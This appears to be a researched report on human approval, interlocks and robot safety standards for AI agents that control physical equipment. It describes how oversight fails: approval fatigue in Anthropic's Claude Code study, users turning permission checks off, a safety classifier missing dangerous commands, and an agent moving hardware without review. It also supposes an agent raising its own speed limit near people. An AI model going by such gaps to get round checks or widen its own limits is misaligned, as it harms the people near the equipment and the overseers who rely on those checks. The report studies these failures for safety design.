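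Osprey separates work that only reads data from work that changes the machine. Under the Advanced Light Source's settings, an operator must approve all write access to the control system. For the undulator experiment, the agent wrote one program to find the range of gaps, one to run the scan and one to plot the results. Only the scan program moved anything, so an operator with time to read just one carefully would know to read that one. Software also analyzes the code before it runs, and a facility can set limits on individual control channels or list the ones an agent may change.

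The agent cut the preparation from several hours to a few minutes. A physicist who spends an afternoon writing and debugging a scan gets to know it well in the process, so someone who receives a finished script from an agent may need to spend some of the saved time understanding it. The agent would still save time if the review took 20 minutes, but it's tempting to skip the review.

While Osprey waits for an answer, it saves the state of the task so the agent can later continue from the same point. The accelerator keeps running during the wait, so if an operator approves a plan after lunch, the beam may have changed since the agent wrote it. Operators can also change the approval settings during a session by typing a short command. This is convenient, but a facility has to decide who may reduce oversight, and when.

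The undulator experiment worked, and the plots showed the beam size stayed stable, as expected. Hellert and colleagues don't report how often operators edited or rejected a plan, how long they took, or whether they ever approved a faulty one. The experiment therefore shows that people can work this way, but not how many errors they catch. Berkeley Lab, which runs the accelerator, says other accelerators, fusion research facilities and major observatories are adopting Osprey. Records from these facilities could eventually provide the missing figures.

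### What the Advanced Photon Source recommends

The Advanced Photon Source, a larger X-ray facility near Chicago, published recommendations in September 2026 based on its own use of agents. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* treats an agent as a fallible operator, not a safety controller. It recommends that a person confirm any action that changes an instrument's state or can't be undone, and that operators be able to override the agent immediately. It advises against relying on the agent to enforce physical limits, because a model may misread or misapply its instructions. Those limits should be built into the equipment's firmware or control system if possible, and otherwise into ordinary code that checks every command.

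The facility also wants each approval to cover a specific piece of equipment and a specific change, under stated conditions. Software should check that the approval is still valid just before the agent acts. Suppose an operator lets an agent move a detector on the condition that the sample stage is out of the way. If someone moves the stage back before the agent acts, the approval should no longer count. An agent's memory of an earlier approval shouldn't authorize anything either, so that a single approval doesn't become a standing permission.

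BAIT MCP, one of the facility's programs, connects agents to the control software that dozens of its experimental stations share. Its developers left out an approval step because they wanted the request to appear in the agent's own software, where the operator is looking, and in the same form for every instrument. As a result, an agent whose software lacks an approval step can move hardware without any review. The developers state this openly, but a laboratory that installed the program without reading the documentation could easily assume that someone else had taken care of approval.

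The control software carries out one operation at a time, so it blocks changes to settings while a scan is running, even if a person has approved them. It can't detect when a person moves a motor by hand or another program sends commands directly. The facility therefore recommends a common lock that every person and program must hold before changing an instrument. It also suggests a separate gateway that lets agents read data but change only the channels a task needs.

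The facility also recommends giving agents a single command such as "acquire an image here" instead of separate commands for the motors, shutter and detector. This should make approval requests easier to judge, although that isn't its main purpose. At one X-ray microscope, a user asked for a fine scan around the center of a boundary in the sample. The agent found the boundary in an earlier image, calculated its center and requested one scan at those coordinates. A person can check one position against a picture much more easily than a long series of motor movements.

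The accelerator that feeds these instruments is harder to protect because it has a few million control channels in a single system and every experiment depends on it. Agents there mostly read data, and so far they can change settings only during well-defined measurements, such as a scan of the magnets in the injector. The recommendations are based on practical experience, and the facility does not report error rates with and without them.

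### Permits to work

Industrial sites have long used a stricter form of plan approval for dangerous maintenance, called a permit to work. It is a written authorization for a particular job, such as welding near a fuel tank or entering a vessel. Under HSE's guidance, it identifies the equipment, the hazards, the precautions and when the work may take place. When the job ends or the shift changes, people have to record the condition of the equipment and pass that information on.

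The last requirement was not met in practice on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform that exploded on July 6, 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry (1990) found that the day shift had removed a pump's relief valve for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. That evening another pump stopped, and the night shift decided to restart the first one. They knew about the pump's maintenance permit but not about the missing valve, which was on a separate permit. Light hydrocarbons leaking from the plate most likely caused the first explosion.

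People had authorized both maintenance jobs, but the danger came from a later decision by people who didn't know what those approvals had allowed. A laboratory could have the same problem if one agent, with permission, takes a cooling pump out of service and another then proposes a heated reaction. An approver who can't see the first permit might find the second plan reasonable. The Advanced Photon Source's repeated check before execution would help if it included the pump's condition.

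A permit takes time to prepare, so it suits unusual jobs with a serious hazard, such as welding near a fuel tank, where someone can inspect the equipment before signing. It would be a poor way to approve every transfer of liquid in a self-driving laboratory.

### Who may control a reactor

US nuclear rules restrict who may act in the first place. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has long barred plants from letting anyone except a licensed operator or senior operator manipulate the controls. According to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, "controls" means equipment that directly affects the reactor's power level or reactivity, which is roughly its tendency to speed up or slow down. The NRC's rules also define an operator as a licensed individual, so an AI agent apparently can't fill that role.

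Newer reactor designs have had the option of using a set of rules called Part 53 since it took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Part 53 keeps the requirement for a licensed person at the controls. eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* also requires a licensed person to monitor the plant while anyone operates other equipment that may affect the reactor's power, with an exception for load following, in which a reactor adjusts its output to electricity demand.

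The staffing rules are more flexible for plants whose safety doesn't depend on people. eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* requires such a plant to meet its safety criteria without human action to limit the effects of an accident, and to have safety features that no credible human error could disable. "Generally licensed" operators then replace individually licensed ones, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The company must prove that the physical design is safe before the more flexible rules apply. An AI laboratory could sensibly follow the same order, relaxing approval only after its interlocks and limits have made the worst outcome tolerable.

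Part 53 also treats refusing an action differently from permitting one. During load following, an operator or an automatic control or protection system must be able to refuse a demand immediately if meeting it could make the plant unsafe. Only a senior or generally licensed operator can approve an emergency action that departs from the plant's license. Letting software refuse actions is usually less risky than letting it approve them, except when a process is already getting worse.

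Under another provision, a licensed person normally has to supervise directly when workers change the reactor's core, for example by loading fuel, and may have no other duties during that time. Most approval systems for AI agents have no such requirement, so the approver may be doing other work, such as answering email.

The rules for very small reactors could change much more. The NRC says a proposed rule called Part 57 would let companies apply for off-site or autonomous operation, and Power Magazine reports that it could allow one licensed operator to oversee a fleet. Part 57 was apparently still a proposal in late October 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes a different rule, about reusing data from government reactor projects, as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under a recent executive order on faster licensing.

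### Approval by a DNA supplier

Some approvals come from outside the laboratory. Many companies that make synthetic DNA screen each order before filling it. They compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and they check that the customer is legitimate. If an AI agent places the order, the supplier can examine the sequence without relying on the agent's description of it. The supplier also has no stake in finishing the experiment on time.

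This approval is well timed because refusing an order leaves no hazardous material to dispose of, and a legitimate customer can answer questions and lose only some time. But the supplier judges only whether the sequence is harmful, not how the laboratory will heat, mix or store anything.

Rules on screening DNA orders differ by country. In 2024 the White House science office issued a framework under which federally funded buyers were to order only from suppliers that screen. An executive order of May 2025 called for officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but no new version appeared by then. Separate US regulations restrict who may possess certain pathogens and toxins, including some of their genetic material, regardless of who made it. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding requirements in December 2025 as part of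 a new biotechnology law. Because these rules have been changing, a laboratory needs to confirm the current ones with its funder and supplier before it lets an agent order DNA.

### Too many alarms

An approval is useful only if the person giving it is able and willing to say no. Process plants have a long record of operators getting more messages than they can handle. The UK's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators received 275 alarms in about 11 minutes, or one every two to three seconds, before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994. EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide, recommends an average of no more than about one alarm every ten minutes during steady operation.

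The Milford Haven operators didn't have time to consider each alarm. People who do have time can still stop reading messages out of habit, because the last hundred were unimportant. Hiring another operator may help with overload but will do little about habit.

If nobody responds to an alarm, the process continues, whereas an agent waiting for approval does nothing. This makes approval safer when waiting is harmless, but it can also pressure people to respond quickly.

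### Medical alerts

Hospitals have measured habitual responses more thoroughly. Electronic prescribing software may warn a doctor about an allergy or a drug interaction, and the doctor can usually override the warning. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

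Many medication alerts are wrong or irrelevant, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. Nanji and colleagues examined about 157,000 alerts in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014). Doctors overrode 53% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half appropriate, which still leaves a large number of bad decisions.

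The number of messages matters too. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance also fell when reminders about the same patient were repeated. The study was observational, so visits with many reminders may have differed in other ways, such as having sicker patients.

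### Permission prompts for software agents

The most direct evidence about AI agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which traditionally asked users before running commands or changing files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so most approvals are probably right. Anthropic therefore tested what happens when a command is clearly dangerous.

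A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. An automatic classifier, which reviews each action and blocks those it rates as too risky, stopped 89% of the same commands.

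The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change. Habit seems to explain part of the problem, but the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared much about what happened in a test environment.

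The published counts also show how much the two safeguards add to each other:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and people caught 6 of them, or about 5%. Having a person review the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89% to just under 90%. People did worse on the commands the classifier missed than on the ones it caught, which suggests that some commands were hard for both. A laboratory that assumed the person's errors were independent of the classifier's would have overestimated its protection.

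Frequent prompts can also lead people to remove the safeguard. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off, and that about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve certain commands automatically. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue".

There are good reasons not to apply these figures directly to a laboratory. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing they cared about at risk, but an accelerator operator who approves a bad scan may have to explain it to dozens of angry scientists. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing prompts with the classifier as its product's default. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Nobody has shown that a classifier for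 software commands can detect a dangerous pump setting.

### Fewer and better-informed approvals

Many designers respond to these problems by asking people less often and giving them more information each time. Some of Anthropic's data support this approach. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently read the plans. But a programmer can reject a plan because it uses the wrong library, so the 39% doesn't show how many dangerous plans users would catch. Anthropic gives no figure for plans comparable to the 13.6% for commands.

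Hospitals have tried reducing interruptions. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. One sorted its alerts by severity, and the other displayed them all the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of the moderately severe alerts at the hospital that sorted its alerts and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the rates were 100% and 34%, but the 100% isn't evidence of better judgment, because an interlock in that hospital's software prevented doctors from overriding those alerts.

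Making a warning harder to override can also cause harm. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (Strom et al., 2010) describes a randomized trial with 1,981 clinicians. It tested an alert that made it almost impossible to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a particular antibiotic. Clinicians gave the desired response to 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But four patients had delays in treatment they needed, and the researchers ended the trial early. An approval system for physical equipment also has to allow for harm from delay, since waiting for permission to open a cooling valve could be worse than opening it unnecessarily.

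Fewer requests also make it easier to have the right person available. At QuEra, some experiments stayed paused all night because Claude was waiting for an answer, and at the University of Washington a slow answer could let the DNA copying run too long. A specialist can set aside half an hour during the day to review a plan, but would not want to be woken to approve each of 60 setpoints.

The drawback is that each approval covers more. A person who wrongly approves a whole scan allows every mistake in it, not just one bad undulator movement. The approver therefore needs better information. For a physical plan, they would need to know how much irreplaceable material it uses, which steps nobody can undo, and what has changed since the agent wrote it. An agent's plan often leaves out these details.

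Asking for approval less often is probably an improvement for routine work, as long as fixed limits and interlocks cover the steps that nobody reviews. There is much less evidence that people would then catch dangerous plans. There appears to be no published test in which laboratory staff reviewed an agent's plans without knowing that some contained a serious physical error.

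## What do robot safety standards require near people?

When someone reaches into the path of a moving robot arm, nobody has time to approve or reject its next command, so the arm has to slow down or stop on its own, whatever task an agent has given it. The main rules for this are in ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025. Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for integrators, who combine a robot with a gripper, sensors and fences to do a particular job.

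A laboratory that bolts a robot arm to a bench beside its own instruments is probably acting as an integrator, even if it doesn't call itself one. Part 2 excludes medical robots, but ISO (2025) notes that laboratory automation doesn't count as medical.

### What changed in 2025

The 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few safety functions, and the new one requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. Typical examples are an emergency stop, a monitored speed limit and a limit on where the arm can go. The new edition also divides robots into two classes. Class I is for very weak robots, whose control systems have to meet easier requirements. IBF Solutions, a machine safety company, expects the vast majority of robots to be in Class II. Other additions include cybersecurity requirements and a test for the maximum force of Class I robots, according to ANSI's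 *ISO 10218-1:2025*.

Part 2 incorporates the content of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO also replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", as IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, points out. This makes sense because the same light arm can be harmless holding a sponge and dangerous holding a scalpel. A laboratory can't assume that a robot is safe just because the supplier calls it collaborative.

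The simplest protection is a guarded space, usually a fence with a gate. Opening the gate stops the robot, and a restart interlock keeps it from restarting just because the gate has closed, since someone may still be inside. A monitored stop can work without a fence. According to InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, the robot stops when a person enters and resumes when the person leaves. Its motors can stay on, as in a category 2 stop, while a safety circuit checks that the arm stays still. This suits a bench where a technician loads plates every hour or so.

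Two other methods let the robot keep moving while people are nearby. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough away that it can always stop before it touches anyone. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too gentle to cause injury.

### How far away is far enough?

The distance required for speed and separation monitoring is a sum:

separation distance = person's movement + robot's movement before it reacts + robot's stopping distance + allowance for reach + allowance for measurement error

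The allowance for reach covers how far a hand or arm can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. In *Safe physical HRI*, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) calculated the sum for a KUKA robot arm moving at up to 1 m/s. The robot needed 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop.

| Part of the sum | Calculation | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 1.6 m/s × 0.53 s | 0.85 |
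| Robot's movement before it reacts | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.5 m/s × 0.43 s | 0.22 |
| Reach | Nobody could enter undetected | 0 |
| Error in the person's position | Added separately | 0 |
| Error in the robot's position | From the robot's specifications | 0.0001 |
| Total | | 1.17 |

The speed of 1.6 m/s is the standard assumption for someone walking toward the robot. The researchers calculated the stopping distance from the arm's average speed while braking, which is less cautious than the specification. With the full speed of 1 m/s, the total would be 1.38 m. They tracked only certain points on the body and the arm, so they added an allowance for the flesh and metal around each point. This brought the distance between the person's nose and the end of the arm to 1.28 m.

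The person's movement makes up nearly three-quarters of the required separation distance, so delays increase it substantially. Each extra tenth of a second before the robot reacts adds 26 cm. Waiting two seconds for a language model to decide would add 5.2 m, which is more space than many laboratories have.

Integrators also have to check that the real robot stops as quickly as the calculation assumes. In COVR's *Maintain safe distance* (2021), a test protocol from a European robot safety project, the tester attaches a measuring wire to the arm, triggers the safety sensor partway through a movement and records how long the arm takes to stop and how far it travels. The protocol recommends repeating each test ten times, and in its example the stopping time varies enough to change the result. With the sensor 1.85 m away, a stop lasting 0.49 seconds requires a distance of 1.84 m and passes, but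 another in the same series lasts 0.53 seconds, which requires 1.90 m, and fails.

### Limits on force

If contact is allowed, the robot has to move slowly enough that a collision stays below the limit for the part of the body it might hit. Svarny and colleagues used this formula from ISO/TS 15066:

*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

- *v* is the highest permitted speed of the robot relative to the person.
- *F* is the highest permitted force. For a brief impact on the chest, the limit is 240 newtons per square centimeter, and they assumed a contact area of 1 cm², which gives 240 newtons.
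- *μ* combines the masses of the person's chest (40 kg) and the moving arm (about 12 kg) into one effective mass, here 9.2 kg.
- *k* is the stiffness of the chest, 25,000 newtons per meter.

The formula permits a speed of 0.50 m/s, and the researchers chose 0.42 m/s to be cautious. The permitted speed is proportional to the contact area, so a tool with a tip of one square millimeter could move at only 5 mm per second. Force limits therefore can't make a robot holding a needle safe at any useful speed.

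The specification doesn't permit a moving robot to hit someone's head at all, so Svarny and colleagues combined the two methods. The robot arm ran at full speed until any part of the person came within 1.33 m, then slowed to 0.42 m/s, and stopped only if the head came within 0.60 m. This arrangement finished the task faster than the others they tried for working near people. But neither the camera nor the software had a safety rating, so the experiment demonstrates the calculation, not a system that a factory could install.

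### Performance levels

A safety function also has to be reliable. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades reliability in five performance levels (PL), from a to e. A dangerous failure is one that would stop the function from working when someone needed it. PL d allows between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per 10 million, the same range as SIL 2 for frequent demands. At the weaker end of that range, one robot running nonstop would have a dangerous failure about every 114 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would have about nine a year.

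Robot makers often had to meet performance level d (PL d), whatever the robot or the job. According to SICK's *More safety for humans and machines*, the new edition of ISO 10218 instead sets a level for each safety function based on the risk. Designers commonly reach PL d with a Category 3 design, in which no single fault can disable the safety function. This usually means two channels, each of which can stop the robot on its own.

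These assessments would be nearly impossible if they had to cover everything an AI agent might tell the robot to do. COVR warns that the safety settings are often part of the robot's program, so any change to the program requires a new validation. If an agent wrote a new program every hour, each one would need to be validated.

Developers can separate the safety function from the program that chooses the task, and test that function under the worst conditions any program could create. If the protected zone is fixed, COVR accepts tests at the highest expected speed and payload. The agent can then choose any movement within those limits, provided it can't change the safety settings.

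But the separation is never complete. COVR treats every tool and workpiece as a separate condition that may need its own tests. If an agent picks up something longer or heavier than anything tested, the arm may reach farther or take longer to stop than the calculation allows for.

### A prototype with two channels

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, presented a prototype in April that uses a language model to help design a safety function but not to run it. The model reads the requirements of ISO 13849 and drafts a rule, which engineers then have to verify. The rule for people near the robot is:

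distance ≥ highest relative speed × signal delay + 1.5 × braking distance

Ordinary software applies the rule while the robot works. Two identical computer boards each check camera images for people and send their own signal to the robot. The robot slows down if a person is in the warning zone, and brakes and then cuts the power if a person is in the stop zone. Each board also checks the other's voltage and checks for a regular "heartbeat" message. If one board fails, the other keeps working during the restart, which can take 40 seconds.

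The researchers measured the delay between camera image and safety signal over 10,000 cycles, in scenes that included a partly hidden worker and several workers at once. The average was 35 to 40 milliseconds, depending on the scene, and the longest delay was 58 milliseconds. A person and a robot approaching each other at a combined 2.6 m/s cover 15 cm in 58 milliseconds.

The team also caused faults deliberately. The system detected a frozen AI chip in 2 milliseconds and a drop in supply voltage in 38 milliseconds. Detecting a failed sensor took 2 seconds, because the designers had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. During those 2 seconds, people would depend entirely on the other board.

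These results show that the design is fast, but they are little evidence that it is reliable enough for PL d. At about 35 milliseconds each, the 10,000 cycles lasted only minutes, whereas PL d concerns failures over millions of hours. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the system failed to see a person. They also didn't measure braking, which the rule covers with its safety margin. The biggest weakness may be that the two boards appear to run the same detection software. If one fails to recognize a worker crouching behind a cart, the other probably will too. The researchers describe the design as a path toward PL d and don't claim full certification.

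### What EU law will require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 20, 2027. It has special rules for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. A European Parliament summary lists these functions among the six categories of machinery and parts whose compliance an outside body must assess.

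Machines with self-evolving behavior, or with logic that lets them operate with varying levels of autonomy, must also meet these requirements:

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- The machine must be able to record data about the safety decisions its software makes, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

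The regulation requires manufacturers to set the limits of each machine's safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. An agent that could raise its own speed limit near people would break this rule. Emergency stops may back up other safeguards but not replace them.

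It is less clear which AI systems count as self-evolving, because the regulation's definitions don't include the term. A model that keeps learning during use presumably counts. A detector that stays the same after training, like the prototype's, may not, but it would still be a device for detecting people, and those devices are on a separate list with its own assessment procedures.

Many laboratories will also need to check whether the regulation applies to them, because it exempts machinery specially designed and built for research and for temporary use in a laboratory. A rig a doctoral student assembles for one project might qualify for the exemption, but a standard robot arm from a catalog probably wouldn't. A laboratory that builds a machine for its own use can count as the manufacturer.

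Machinery had been subject to both the EU's machinery rules and its AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, kept the January date but stopped the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028.

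The Social Europe opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that this temporarily leaves AI safety functions in machinery without equivalent AI-specific rules. The gap may be smaller than it sounds, because the 2028 date matches the start of the AI Act's own high-risk rules for such products. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the general health and safety requirements still apply in the meantime, but accepts that the real effect depends on what the Commission writes.

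### Boiling water and acid

Distance and force limits cover how a robot moves but not what it is carrying. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) gives the example of a robot pouring boiling water from a kettle. The tilt, flow and path are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

The objection is correct because, according to ISO's own description, Part 2 doesn't cover hazards from loads that could be dangerous in themselves, such as molten metals, acids and bases. It also doesn't cover the processing of materials or use in potentially explosive environments. A laboratory robot can therefore meet every distance and force requirement while carrying an open beaker of acid past someone's face.

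A protective stop can itself cause an accident. The arm in the worked example slows from 1 m/s to zero in 0.43 seconds. If it were carrying liquid in a beaker 10 cm wide, the stop would tilt the liquid's surface by about 13 degrees and raise it about 1.2 cm at the front edge, or more if it sloshed. The distance formula does not account for danger that continues after the robot stops, such as spilled liquid that is still moving.

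The limits are still useful, because an arm that can break a rib is dangerous with or without acid, but someone has to assess the load separately. This is often manageable in a laboratory, where people know in advance that a bottle contains acid and can require a lid, a screen or a slower route. If an agent chooses the reagents, the assessment has to cover the most dangerous liquid it could choose. Assessing the load is much harder in a home, because nobody can list everything a robot might pick up.

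Another response is to have software recognize the context. Huang and colleagues argue that distance sensors can't distinguish a trained operator from an intruder, or normal work from a dangerous action. They tested AI models that look for abnormal objects and behavior, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models averaged 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behavior, and scored 0.45 on one set of objects. They ran on a separate workstation and weren't part of the working safety system. In the LABSHIELD benchmark, cameras had particular trouble with transparent glassware, so a beaker of acid is hard for them to recognize.

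Barez prefers safeguards that don't depend on the AI being right, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. These would protect the child from the arm, but the boiling water could still reach the child. For dangerous loads, independent safeguards also have to cover the container.

### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots need power to stay upright, a problem that existing rules mostly don't address. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. A robot arm with brakes stays where it is when its power is cut, but a walking robot can fall on someone. A robot 1.7 m tall can hit a person about that far away by toppling over, so its stopping distance has to include the fall.

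ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that actively balance, whether on legs or wheels. Novanta, a company taking part in the work, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that it began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. By mid-2026 a committee draft was under review. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and ISO plans a separate part on installation. Like ISO 10218, the draft leaves out hazards from loads such as acids and molten metals, so it won't resolve the objection about context.

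A different standard, for personal care robots, covers robots in homes, and ISO is revising it too. The proposed version addresses hazard identification, risk assessment and different situations of use, but sets no limits and proposes no test methods. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, considers this a problem, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026).

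China already has a national standard specifically for humanoids. According to Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations*, the Chinese standard certifies the robot's intelligence, while North American practice certifies the workspace. Certifying the workspace makes it easier to consider what the robot will carry and who will be nearby, but it is less suited to a robot sold mainly for its ability to walk to a different job.

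Developers are mostly building safety functions that run alongside the AI. NVIDIA sells a system called Halos for Robotics that puts safety hardware in the same module as the AI processor. It can also use cameras around the worksite, which may detect a person the robot's own body blocks from view. Agility, which makes the Digit humanoid for factories and warehouses, is the first humanoid company to use Halos, according to Manufacturing Digital's *NVIDIA & Agility*.

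According to IoT Tech News, NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory that checks partners' products against ISO 13849, and Agility has submitted Digit's software for a cybersecurity check. An inspection can find design errors before a robot works near people. But NVIDIA has a commercial interest in products that use its platform, so an assessment by a body without that interest would be stronger evidence.
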